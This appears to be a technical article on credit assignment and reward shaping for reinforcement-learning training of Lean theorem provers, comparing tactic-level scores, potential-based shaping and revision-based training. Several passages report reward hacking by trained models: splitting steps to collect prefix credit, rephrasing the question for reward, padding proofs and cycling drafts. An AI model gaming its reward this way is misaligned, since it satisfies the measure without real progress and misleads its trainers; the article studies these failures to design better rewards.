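| Tactic from the first error onwards | −0.58 | −0.35 | −0.93 |

A sound tactic in a rejected proof still gets a negative weight, only 0.05 better than a failing one.

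If Lean rejects all four proofs, the GRPO advantages are zero and the first tokens get weights of −0.05 or −0.1. A penalty shared by all the alternatives at a prefix cancels on average, but the 0.05 gap between the two weights does not. The method can therefore learn from a group with no accepted proof, and it learns to prefer tactics that run without an error.

The scores also have two small side effects in such groups. The token that ends a proof belongs to no tactic, so it gets a weight of 0, while starting another tactic carries a penalty of at least 0.05. This slightly favours stopping early, although Kim and Yun report that average proof length stayed stable. They also score every tactic 0 if Lean runs for more than 15 seconds, so a proof that times out scores slightly higher than one that Lean finishes checking and rejects.

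### Small gains over outcome-only training

Kim and Yun trained on 10,000 problems from STP, a collection of 3.26 million proofs, and sampled four proofs per problem. The models wrote up to 1,024 tokens of Lean code per proof, with no reasoning in ordinary language. Training took less than a day on four graphics cards.

The table gives the percentage of theorems that STP-Lean, a prover with 7 billion parameters, solved within 32 or 64 attempts each:

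| Training | miniF2F, 32 | miniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 55.9 ± 0.2 | 56.7 ± 0.2 | 17.2 ± 0 | 19.1 ± 0.4 |
| GRPO with an outcome reward | 55.7 ± 1.0 | 57.9 ± 0.5 | 17.4 ± 0.6 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |
| GRPO plus tactic scores | 57.1 ± 0.8 | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 18.6 ± 0.3 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |
| Credit based on returns | 55.3 ± 0.4 | 57.5 ± 0.2 | 18.1 ± 0.3 | 18.6 ± 0.3 |

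With 64 attempts on miniF2F, training with the tactic scores beat GRPO by 1.3 points, or about three of the 244 theorems. On ProofNet with 64 attempts, no form of training improved on the original model.

Kim and Yun repeated the comparison with a version of DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 that they had fine-tuned on 500,000 STP samples. There the tactic scores beat GRPO by 0.4 to 1.0 points. Across both models, the method beat GRPO in seven of eight comparisons and tied in the other, so it probably helps a little. The figures come from each run's final checkpoint, so the spreads probably reflect random variation in sampling proofs, not in training.

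### A potential that depends on the ending

Kim and Yun take one finished proof, set the potential of its last state to zero and work backwards, choosing each earlier potential so that the change across a tactic equals the tactic's score. The ideal potential would be the value of each prefix, which they don't estimate.

This can be done for any list of numbers. The question is whether a prefix gets the same potential in every proof that contains it. Suppose the model writes two proofs of a theorem that share their first two tactics. In one proof the third tactic fails, and in the other it completes the proof:

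| State | Score in the rejected proof | Potential | Score in the accepted proof | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The theorem | | 0.20 | | −3 |
| After tactic 1 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 1 | −2 |
| After tactic 2 | −0.05 | 0.10 | 1 | −1 |
| After tactic 3 | −0.1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Before the model has written anything, the theorem has a potential of 0.2 in one proof and −3 in the other, so the potential is not a function of the state.

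Kim and Yun also write that this potential ranks states in the same order as the value, with successful proofs highest, prefixes before an error next and prefixes after an error lowest. The scores follow this order, but the potential they construct from the scores does not. In the example, the accepted proof has a lower potential than the rejected proof until the end. The rejected proof's potential also falls from 0.2 to 0.1 while its tactics are still sound, although its value would usually be rising.

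No other potential would work either. Potential-based shaping gives a move between two particular states the same reward every time, but here the second tactic's reward is −0.05 in one proof and 1 in the other. Potential-based shaping would also add the same total to every proof of the theorem, but here the added total is −0.2 for the rejected proof, 3 for the accepted one, and 30 for an accepted proof with 30 tactics.

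Kim and Yun present shaping as a way to understand and design the scores, and write that their goal "is not to claim a formal optimality guarantee".

Researchers have tried before to convert arbitrary rewards to a potential-based form. According to *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025), a 2015 method did this for any reward that depends only on the current move, using potentials that vary with the action and the time. A 2022 paper then showed that the conversion could change the optimal policy, and proposed shrinking the extra rewards to zero by the end of training. A trainer could shrink the tactic scores in the same way, so that the last part of training uses only Lean's verdict.

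The growing totals may also explain why credit based on returns did worse. If the returns are plain sums of the scores, the first tactic of an accepted proof gets a return of 5 in a 5-tactic proof and 20 in a 20-tactic proof. Training would then favour long proofs and put most of the weight on their opening tactics. Subtracting the acceptance rate from every score would make these sums smaller, but they would still grow with length.

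*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) identifies summing as the main reason that models learn to exploit step rewards in ordinary-language reasoning, because it draws them towards high-scoring steps. Potential-based rewards don't have this problem, since their sum from any prefix to the end is −Φ(sₜ) however many steps remain. Kim and Yun's experiment is therefore evidence against summing these particular scores, but not against using returns with a valid potential.

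### Sound tactics that lead nowhere

The appendix by Kim and Yun also claims that value rises along every error-free prefix, which is true only on average.

Suppose a prefix has a value of 0.20 and the next tactic has an 80% chance of running without an error, so the average value after an error-free tactic is 0.25. If half of the error-free tactics lead to a value of 0.45 and half to 0.05, the average is still 0.25, but a tactic from the worse half cuts the chance of success from 0.20 to 0.05. Their formula for the value doesn't capture this because it multiplies the chances along the path one proof took, while the value of a prefix has to average over all the paths the model might take from there.

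A sound tactic can turn a provable goal into an unprovable one. *Beyond Theorem Proving* (2025) explains that proving all the goals a tactic creates is always enough to prove the original goal, but only "safe" tactics guarantee that the new goals are provable whenever the original is. Choosing to prove A when the goal is "A or B" is not safe, since A may be false even if B is true.

Safe tactics can be a waste of effort too, as in a failed proof that Kim and Yun examine. The problem, from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, concerns functions f from integers to integers that satisfy

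f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b))

for all a and b. The prover has to show that these are exactly the functions that are zero everywhere or have the form f(z) = 2z + c.

The model assumed the equation and wrote out nine special cases, with a and b each equal to 0, 1 or 2. It simplified them and called `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic on integers. This failed because the goal was about an unknown function at an arbitrary integer, which `omega` can't handle.

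The special cases only restrict f at particular numbers. A standard argument substitutes a = 0 and a = −1 but keeps b general, which gives two equations with the same right-hand side:

f(0) + 2f(b) = f(f(b))
f(−2) + 2f(b + 1) = f(f(b))

Together they show that f(b + 1) − f(b) is the same for every b, so f is a straight line.

The model's 14 tactics before `omega` ran without errors, and each scored −0.05. The nine special cases were safe because the original equation was still available afterwards. But if writing them out made the model more likely to try `omega` next, they lowered its chance of success. Kim and Yun note that their scheme doesn't detect that these steps made no real progress. A sound tactic that was essential to the argument would also have scored −0.05 in this proof.

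*MathAdv* (2026) suggests that such cases are common. It finds four recurring failures: proofs that leave part of the claim unproved, commands that can't establish the current claim, invented names of library results, and repeated commands that change nothing. Lean can identify the tactic that uses an invented name. But a proof that skips a required case may consist entirely of sound tactics, and some commands that change nothing run without errors.

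### What the scores measure instead

The scores make more sense as noisy estimates of the chance of success. Let Q be the probability that the model goes on to complete the proof after a sound tactic. The tactic then scores 1 with probability Q and −0.05 otherwise, so its expected score is

Q + (1 − Q) × (−0.05) = 1.05Q − 0.05.

The expected score is 0.265 if Q is 0.3 and close to zero if Q is 0.05. A failing tactic has no chance of success and always scores −0.1. On average, then, a sound tactic that hurts the proof scores less than one that helps, even though both score −0.05 when the proof fails.

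But an outcome reward already provides this information. Let R be Lean's verdict, 1 or 0. Each tactic's score is R plus a penalty, which is 0 in an accepted proof and −0.05 or −0.1 in a rejected one. The weight on a tactic's first token is therefore

(R − mean)/std + (R − mean) + penalty.

The first term is the GRPO advantage, and the second is the same quantity before division by the standard deviation. Their sum is the GRPO advantage multiplied by 1 + std. In a group of four that contains both accepted and rejected proofs, the standard deviation is 0.43 or 0.5, so first tokens get 43% or 50% more weight than other tokens. Only the small penalties contain information that doesn't come from the verdict.

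Extra weight on first tokens makes the model learn faster at those points without reversing which tactic the verdicts favour. It therefore departs less from the guarantee than crediting each tactic with the change in an arbitrary potential, which can teach the model to avoid a correct step.

The penalties can reverse a preference when success is rare. Suppose the model chooses between `nlinarith`, which usually fails here but occasionally leads to a proof, and a rewrite that always runs but never helps. If Lean rejects the other three proofs in the group, the average weights on the first tokens are:

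| | Tactic fails | Tactic runs, proof rejected | Proof accepted | Average weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in each case | −0.10 | −0.05 | 2.48 | |
| Rewrite | 0% | 100% | 0% | −0.05 |
| `nlinarith` | 90% | 9% | 1% | −0.07 |

With the tactic scores, training favours the rewrite, although only `nlinarith` ever leads to a proof. GRPO alone would favour `nlinarith`. Training with the tactic scores also favours `nlinarith` once it leads to a proof about 2% of the time, so the problem affects only very hard theorems. But on those theorems, the penalties supply most of the training signal.

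### Where the improvement comes from

Kim and Yun trained several variants of STP-Lean, which give some idea of how much the penalties matter. The spreads are as large as 1 point, so small differences mean little:

| Version | miniF2F, 32 | miniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward only | 55.7 | 57.9 | 17.4 | 19.0 |
| Full method | 57.1 | 59.2 | 18.6 | 19.0 |
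| Score of −0.1 for every tactic in a rejected proof | 57.7 | 58.7 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| Score of −0.5 from the first error onwards | 57.0 | 59.2 | 17.6 | 18.6 |
| No first-error rule | 56.4 | 58.2 | 17.4 | 18.3 |
| Score applied to every token of the tactic | 56.3 | 57.8 | 18.1 | 18.1 |
| Score applied to the last token | 56.7 | 57.5 | 17.2 | 17.7 |

The version that gives every tactic in a rejected proof a score of −0.1 ignores where the error is. It still beat outcome-only training on miniF2F, by 2.0 points with 32 attempts and 0.8 with 64, so most of the gain on that test doesn't seem to depend on locating the error. On ProofNet, the full method did about a point better than this version, so locating the error may matter more there.

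Which token gets the score also appears to matter. With 64 attempts on miniF2F, the gain over GRPO disappeared when Kim and Yun applied the score to every token or only to the last one. This fits the idea that much of the benefit comes from extra weight on the choice of tactic. A direct test would be to multiply the GRPO advantage at each tactic's first token by about 1.5 and leave out the tactic scores.

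### The case for and against the first-error rule

The first-error rule fits the fact that a proof can't recover after its first error. It gives all later tactics the same score, so on average training favors none of them over the others.

Without the rule, tactics that Lean skips after a failure would count as sound because they don't appear in the error log, and they would score higher than the tactic that failed.

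However, the rule discards information about parts of a proof that don't depend on the error. For example, after a mistake inside a `have` step with its own `by` block, Lean continues normally, but the rule still scores every later tactic −0.1. If a proof states six separate lemmas and only the proof of the first is wrong, the rule scores all six as failures. Without the rule, the five good proofs would score −0.05, and the model could learn something about proving lemmas even though this attempt failed.

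The version without the rule did slightly worse, so discarding this information does not seem to have hurt performance. But the provers in these experiments wrote short proofs, and discarding it might do more harm to a model that plans many independent lemmas.

### Rewarding the sound part of a failed proof

A sound tactic in a rejected proof normally gets a negative weight, so a trainer might prefer to reward it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried this for mathematics in ordinary language in *Save the Good Prefix*. A separate model finds the first wrong step in each failed solution. Tokens in the rewarded part before that step get a credit of 0.5, tokens in a correct solution get 1, and all others get 0. The trainer then subtracts the group's average.

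The approach assumes that failed solutions contain steps worth keeping. Liu and colleagues sampled 3,000 failed solutions and found that 88% had at least one correct step before the first error. These opening steps made up 34% of a solution on average. They also sampled 32 solutions to each of 30 competition problems. On 8 problems where every solution failed, the model succeeded at least once when it continued from the correct openings. But it made 32 attempts from each opening, up to 1,024 per problem, so some of those successes may come from the extra attempts.

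Averaged over eight benchmarks, the method beat GRPO by 1.4 to 1.9 points on three models. Liu and colleagues first had to correct an earlier version, which rewarded the whole opening before the error. The model had learned to split its work into more and more steps, moving text from the faulty step into smaller steps that counted as correct. Withholding the reward from the last stretch before the error reduced the problem. *ScalePRM* (2025) reports the same behaviour when 40% of the reward came from the average correctness of the steps, and that reward gave the worst results of those the paper compared.

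In Lean, the trainer wouldn't need another model to find the first error, but the prover could pad its proofs just as easily. A positive reward for sound tactics would have encouraged all nine special cases in the olympiad proof, and the prover could have added more. The score of −0.05 avoids this incentive, but it also weakens the incentive to keep a good opening.

### Restoring the total or measuring progress

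A trainer can keep step rewards without letting them change which finished proof earns the most. In *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026) subtract each solution's average step reward from the reward for every step in it. The step rewards then add up to zero, so the total reward depends only on the verdict. For the rejected proof with scores of −0.05, −0.05 and −0.1, the corrected scores are about +0.017, +0.017 and −0.033. Every tactic in an accepted proof gets a corrected score of 0.

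Forbes and colleagues checked the correction on a dataset of about 84,000 solutions in which each step is labelled +1 or −1. With the original labels, 3.2% of the solutions were wrong but had the highest total reward for their question. With the correction, no wrong solution had the highest total. They did not train a model on the corrected rewards.

The correction preserves the ranking of finished proofs, but crediting tactics individually, or by the sum of the later scores, can still bias the update at each token. This is because the average depends on the whole proof, so an early tactic's corrected score depends on what the model writes later.

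To avoid rewarding sound but useless steps, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, reward each step by how much it changes the probability of reaching a correct answer. They show that if this probability is for the model being trained, the average update points in the same direction as with an outcome reward alone, so they use a second model's probability of success instead.

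A very strong or very weak second model doesn't distinguish useful steps from useless ones, because the strong one can solve the problem both before and after a useless step, and the weak one fails both times. When the reward was the chance of success itself instead of the change in it, and the second model was strong, the trained model learned only to rephrase the question. Each rephrasing left the chance of success high and so earned a large reward.

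In experiments on mathematics in ordinary language, with models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, rewarding progress raised accuracy by more than 7 points over an outcome reward. Training this way also took about a sixth as many iterations to reach the outcome-trained model's accuracy. That comparison leaves out the sampling needed to train a predictor of the second model's success.

Setlur and colleagues reward each step by how much it changes a potential, the second model's chance of success from each prefix. They don't add later changes to a step's credit, so the potentials don't cancel. Their method can teach the model something new because it gives up the guarantee of potential-based shaping, but it works only if the rewards from the second model are broadly right for the model in training.

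## Does shaping work normally when the prover revises its proof?

Potential-based shaping keeps its guarantee when a prover revises its proof, and the error count becomes a more promising potential. In a single pass, a proof with one error fails just as a proof with six does. But many provers now compile a draft, read Lean's messages and write another draft. A failed draft can then still lead to a correct proof, and the chance that it does may depend on its number of errors.

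### Drafts as states

For a prover that revises, the natural state is the theorem plus all the drafts and Lean's messages so far, and the action is the next draft. Lean compiles that draft and adds its messages to the state. *OProver* (2026), which trains a Lean prover to revise, uses a smaller state: the theorem, some similar proofs from a library, the latest draft and Lean's messages about it. Both states include the messages about the latest draft, and therefore its error count.

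Revising whole drafts avoids most of the difficulties with partial proofs. The trainer doesn't have to cut a proof or close its goals with `sorry`, because each draft is a complete text that Lean has already compiled. Later drafts can't change an earlier count, since each draft gets its own messages. A timeout on a busy machine is also harmless if the trainer reads the count from the stored messages and doesn't compile the draft again, because the timeout is then a chance event that the state records.

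### Two runs with the same total

Let the potential be minus the number of errors in the latest draft, with a potential of zero before the first draft and at the end of the episode. Take γ = 1 and compare two runs of three drafts:

| | Errors, run A | Shaping reward | Errors, run B | Shaping reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft 1 | 5 | −5 | 5 | −5 |
| Draft 2 | 2 | +3 | 2 | +3 |
| Draft 3 | 0 | +2 | 2 | 0 |
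| Closing payment | | 0 | | +2 |
| Total | | 0 | | 0 |

Run A ends with an accepted proof and run B with a rejected one, but shaping adds nothing to either run's total reward. The final shaping reward returns the potential to zero when the drafts run out. In run B, it adds back the 2 points still deducted for the prover's remaining errors.

If the trainer leaves out the closing shaping reward, run B's total falls to −2 while run A's stays at 0. The shaping rewards then add up to minus the number of errors in the last draft, regardless of the earlier drafts. This is partial credit for the finished proof, and it gives the prover the same incentive to finish on a short, unambitious draft with only one error.

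The mistake is easy to make because training code usually ends the episode with the last draft, without a separate closing step. The trainer then has to add the closing reward to the last draft's reward, which makes the last draft's reward +2 in both runs. The last draft's error count therefore doesn't affect that reward, which makes sense because the prover won't get to revise that draft.

A prover that revises can also cycle between better and worse drafts, which a prover writing a single proof can't do. Suppose its drafts alternate between 5 errors and 2. With potential-based shaping, it gains 3 points each time a draft improves and loses 3 each time one gets worse. If the trainer rewarded improvements and ignored the drafts that got worse, the prover could earn 3 points per cycle until it ran out of drafts, like the bicycle-riding agent that earned reward by riding in circles.

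### Each draft needs its own credit

*Leanabell-Prover-V2* applies a single weight to the model's reasoning, first proof and revised proof. The response also contains Lean's messages, but the weight doesn't apply to them. The shaping rewards add zero to the total reward for such a response, so they have no effect in GRPO, just as with a single proof.

For the potential to matter, the trainer has to give each draft its own weight. The shaped return of a draft is R − Φ(s), where R is the final verdict and s is the state before the draft. With a potential of −0.1 per error, the weights in the two runs are:

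| | Run A (accepted) | Run B (rejected) |
|---|---|---|
| Draft 1 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Draft 2, after 5 errors | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Draft 3, after 2 errors | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The runs differ by 1 in every row, which is the difference between their verdicts. The potential is again a baseline, so it can only change the noise.

Shaping can help when the trainer also subtracts the group mean. Suppose half the responses for a theorem end in an accepted proof. Before any division by the standard deviation, the weight on a draft is then R − 0.5 + 0.1 × (errors in the previous draft). The baseline is therefore 0.5 minus 0.1 for each error in the previous draft, which is zero after five errors. If the model can never repair a draft with five errors, the average squared weight on the next draft falls from 0.25 to 0. But if the model repairs it half the time, the average rises from 0.25 to 0.5.

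Crediting each draft only with its own change in error count would be riskier than crediting it with the return. Suppose a draft states six lemmas and fails to prove five of them. Replacing it with `simp` alone, which fails with one error, would receive 4 points, while repairing two of the lemmas would receive 2. The model would learn to abandon its plan. The return also includes all later rewards, and under it the two revisions differ only in how often they eventually lead to a proof.

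Another approach is to train on each draft as a separate task. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (Lin, Tang et al., 2025) did this in reinforcement learning. Half of the prompts asked for a new proof, and the other half supplied a failed proof with Lean's messages and asked for a correction. If GRPO samples several corrections of the same failed proof, they all start with the same error count, so the starting potential cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean. The mean reward also estimates the chance of repairing that draft, which the error count was supposed to predict.

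This approach gives a first draft no credit for being easy to repair. *OProver* has the same limitation. It gives each draft a reward of 0.8 if Lean accepts it, plus 0.2 for correct formatting, and 0 if Lean rejects it. A failed draft that leads to a proof in the next round therefore earns no more than one that never leads to a proof.

*OProver* also compares all the drafts for a theorem in one pool, including both first attempts and later revisions. The pool's mean is the same for a draft that needs one small correction as for one that needs a new idea. A potential could therefore add information if it predicts which drafts the model will repair.

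### Does a lower count predict a successful repair?

A lower count can mean that less is wrong, but it can also mean that Lean stopped looking. Correcting a syntax error, or a failed tactic in the main block, can therefore expose mistakes that it had hidden. The table shows the error counts for a proof with three mistakes if the prover corrects one problem per draft:

| Where the mistakes are | Draft 1 | Draft 2 | Draft 3 | Draft 4 | Draft 5 |
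|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One after another in the main block | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| In separate `have` steps | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| In separate `have` steps, with a missing parenthesis | 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Every revision in the table improves the proof, but in the first row the count doesn't change until the proof is finished. In the last row, the count rises by 2 when the prover adds the parenthesis, so the shaping reward for that correction is −2 points. Later drafts recover those points and the total is still zero, but the count is a poor measure of progress at that step.

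The number of errors in a draft may also be a poor measure of the remaining work if the model starts again instead of fixing the draft. Wang and colleagues tried to build repair examples by giving the 8-billion-parameter version of Goedel-Prover-V2 failed proofs from a smaller prover. Goedel-Prover-V2 typically rewrote the proof from scratch, with a different structure and different reasoning.

A useful potential has to predict which of two drafts of the *same* theorem the model is more likely to repair, because the group mean already reflects each theorem's difficulty. A draft's error count would probably correlate with success across a set of theorems, since harder theorems tend to produce drafts with more errors, but it might not predict success among drafts of the same theorem. A trainer could test this by sampling several revisions of each draft and comparing their success rates with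 the error counts, one theorem at a time.

The repair dataset by Wang and colleagues shows how often models succeed at a single repair, but not how this varies with the count. On 1,835 test proofs, a general model with 4 billion parameters repaired 1.1% before training on the dataset and 27.4% after. Goedel-Prover-V2 with 32 billion parameters repaired 26.8% without this training. The training also taught the smaller model to explain each error, and training it on repairs alone raised its rate to 31.2%. Training without the explanations also raised the rate for Goedel-Prover-V2's 8-billion-parameter version, from 34.6% to 36.7%.

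These models learned from examples of correct repairs, without reinforcement learning. Each faulty proof was also close to a correct one. A prover's own failed draft may instead rest on an idea that can't work, in which case no small correction will fix it.

### What revising adds in Lean

Training with checker feedback can improve a prover even when its reward contains only verdicts. The researchers behind *Leanabell-Prover-V2* started from two provers with 7 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned them on about 7,000 examples, including some 4,000 in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had corrected a failed proof. Reinforcement learning then used the success-or-failure reward, with a smaller one for formatting. The table gives the share of miniF2F theorems solved with 32 responses each:

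| | Kimina-Prover | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 63.1% | 75.6% |
| Reinforcement learning without feedback | 65.5% | 75.6% |
| With feedback, first draft only | 64.7% | 75.4% |
| With feedback, one revision | 68.4% | 76.6% |
| With feedback, three revisions | 69.2% | 76.6% |

The first drafts were no better than those of the models trained without feedback, so the advantage came from revising. Some of that advantage could come from the extra drafts, because 32 responses with one revision contain up to 64 proofs. But the base models solved only 67.2% and 76.2% with 128 attempts, so revising did better than four times as many attempts. The gain is 13 theorems for Kimina-Prover. For DeepSeek-Prover-V2 it is only two or three, which could be chance.

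Dividing by length can cause practical problems when the prover writes several drafts. In the same experiments, training collapsed under GRPO, which divides by each response's length, but was stable under DAPO's rule. The researchers' explanation is that responses with revisions vary widely in length, and averaging weakens the signal from the long ones.

Lin and colleagues found a similar benefit from revision with stronger models. With 32 attempts per theorem and up to two revisions per attempt, their 32-billion-parameter model solved 90.4% of miniF2F, compared with 88.1% without revisions. The 8-billion-parameter model solved 86.7% with revisions and 84.6% without. On an earlier version of PutnamBench with 644 problems, the larger model solved 57 with revisions and 43 without.

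Extra drafts could explain much of the miniF2F gain. With two revisions each, 32 attempts can produce up to 96 drafts per theorem, and the larger model solved 90.5% with 128 fresh attempts. However, revising takes less text. Lin and colleagues allowed 40,000 tokens for an attempt with its revisions and 30,000 for a single proof, so the total token limit for 32 revised attempts was a third of the limit for 128 fresh ones.

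The prover also uses the content of Lean's error messages, which a bare count leaves out. When Lin and colleagues allowed up to five revisions and a longer context, the larger model solved 92.7% with 32 attempts, slightly more than it solved with 8,192 fresh attempts. Removing the error messages from the prompt clearly lowered the results.

### Rewards for improvement between drafts

Researchers have tested rewards for partly successful drafts in ordinary programming, where the natural measure of progress is the share of test cases that a program passes. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) includes an improvement bonus equal to 0.1 times the difference between the new program's pass rate and the best earlier one. Returning to a previous best after a worse draft therefore earns no bonus, which removes the incentive to alternate between worse and better drafts.

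The bonus has no closing payment, so it isn't potential-based shaping. It also does less than its formula suggests. Chen and colleagues treat each revision as a separate task and use GRPO to compare 16 new programs written from the same history. The best earlier pass rate is the same for all 16, so subtracting it doesn't change the differences between the failed programs. What remains is a small partial credit for the new program's own pass rate. (A correct program in the right format always earns exactly 1, because the total reward has a cap.)

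The main part of the reward also gives partial credit, but in coarse steps: 1 for a correct program, 0.2 for an incorrect one that passes at least half the tests, 0 for one that passes some but fewer than half, and −0.1 for one that passes none. Chen and colleagues chose these steps because rewarding the exact pass rate had trained models to keep writing partly correct programs.

The training improved revision. The starting model was a version of Qwen3-8B already trained by reinforcement learning to write single programs. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, training on revisions raised the success rate of first programs from 29.8% to 30.8%, and the rate after eight revisions from 34.6% to 38.0%. These figures don't show how much the improvement bonus contributed, since it was only one part of the reward.

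Chen and colleagues justify training one revision at a time by appealing to one-step recoverability, which means that a bad draft does limited harm because the next one can still be correct. An ideal prover would also have this property, since it could ignore a failed draft and write a correct proof. As long as it could write another draft, its chance of success would be 1, however many errors the last one had. The error count can therefore help predict success only if the prover is imperfect and its mistakes carry over from one draft to the next.

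In *Beyond Binary*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) give each draft its own credit by adding two advantages together. One compares the final verdicts of whole runs, and the other compares individual drafts' test results. The second advantage rewards a draft for how well it did, not for how much it improved on the previous draft, so the terms don't cancel when summed over a run.

They also found that a plain pass rate could give worse results than a reward of 1 or 0. Most tests are easy. For 53% of the problems in one training set, more than 90% of the tests were passed by over 80% of the model's programs. A program could therefore beat the group average by passing a few more easy tests, without doing better on the hard ones. Giving more weight to tests that few programs pass corrected this, and the complete method beat the alternatives by up to 8.8 percentage points. An error count has a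 similar weakness, because a misspelled lemma name counts as much as a failure to prove the main step.

Tan removed Dafny tasks with weak specifications, then trained a model on the rest over several rounds of verifier feedback. The share of programs that verified rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. This is further evidence that models can learn over rounds of verifier feedback, but it doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding improvement.

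None of this work tests rewarding a Lean prover for reducing the number of errors from one draft to the next. The Lean provers described here learned from verdicts or from examples of successful repairs. The programming results may not carry over to Lean, because every draft of a program is run on the same tests, whereas a Lean prover can change how many errors are possible by stating more or fewer lemmas.
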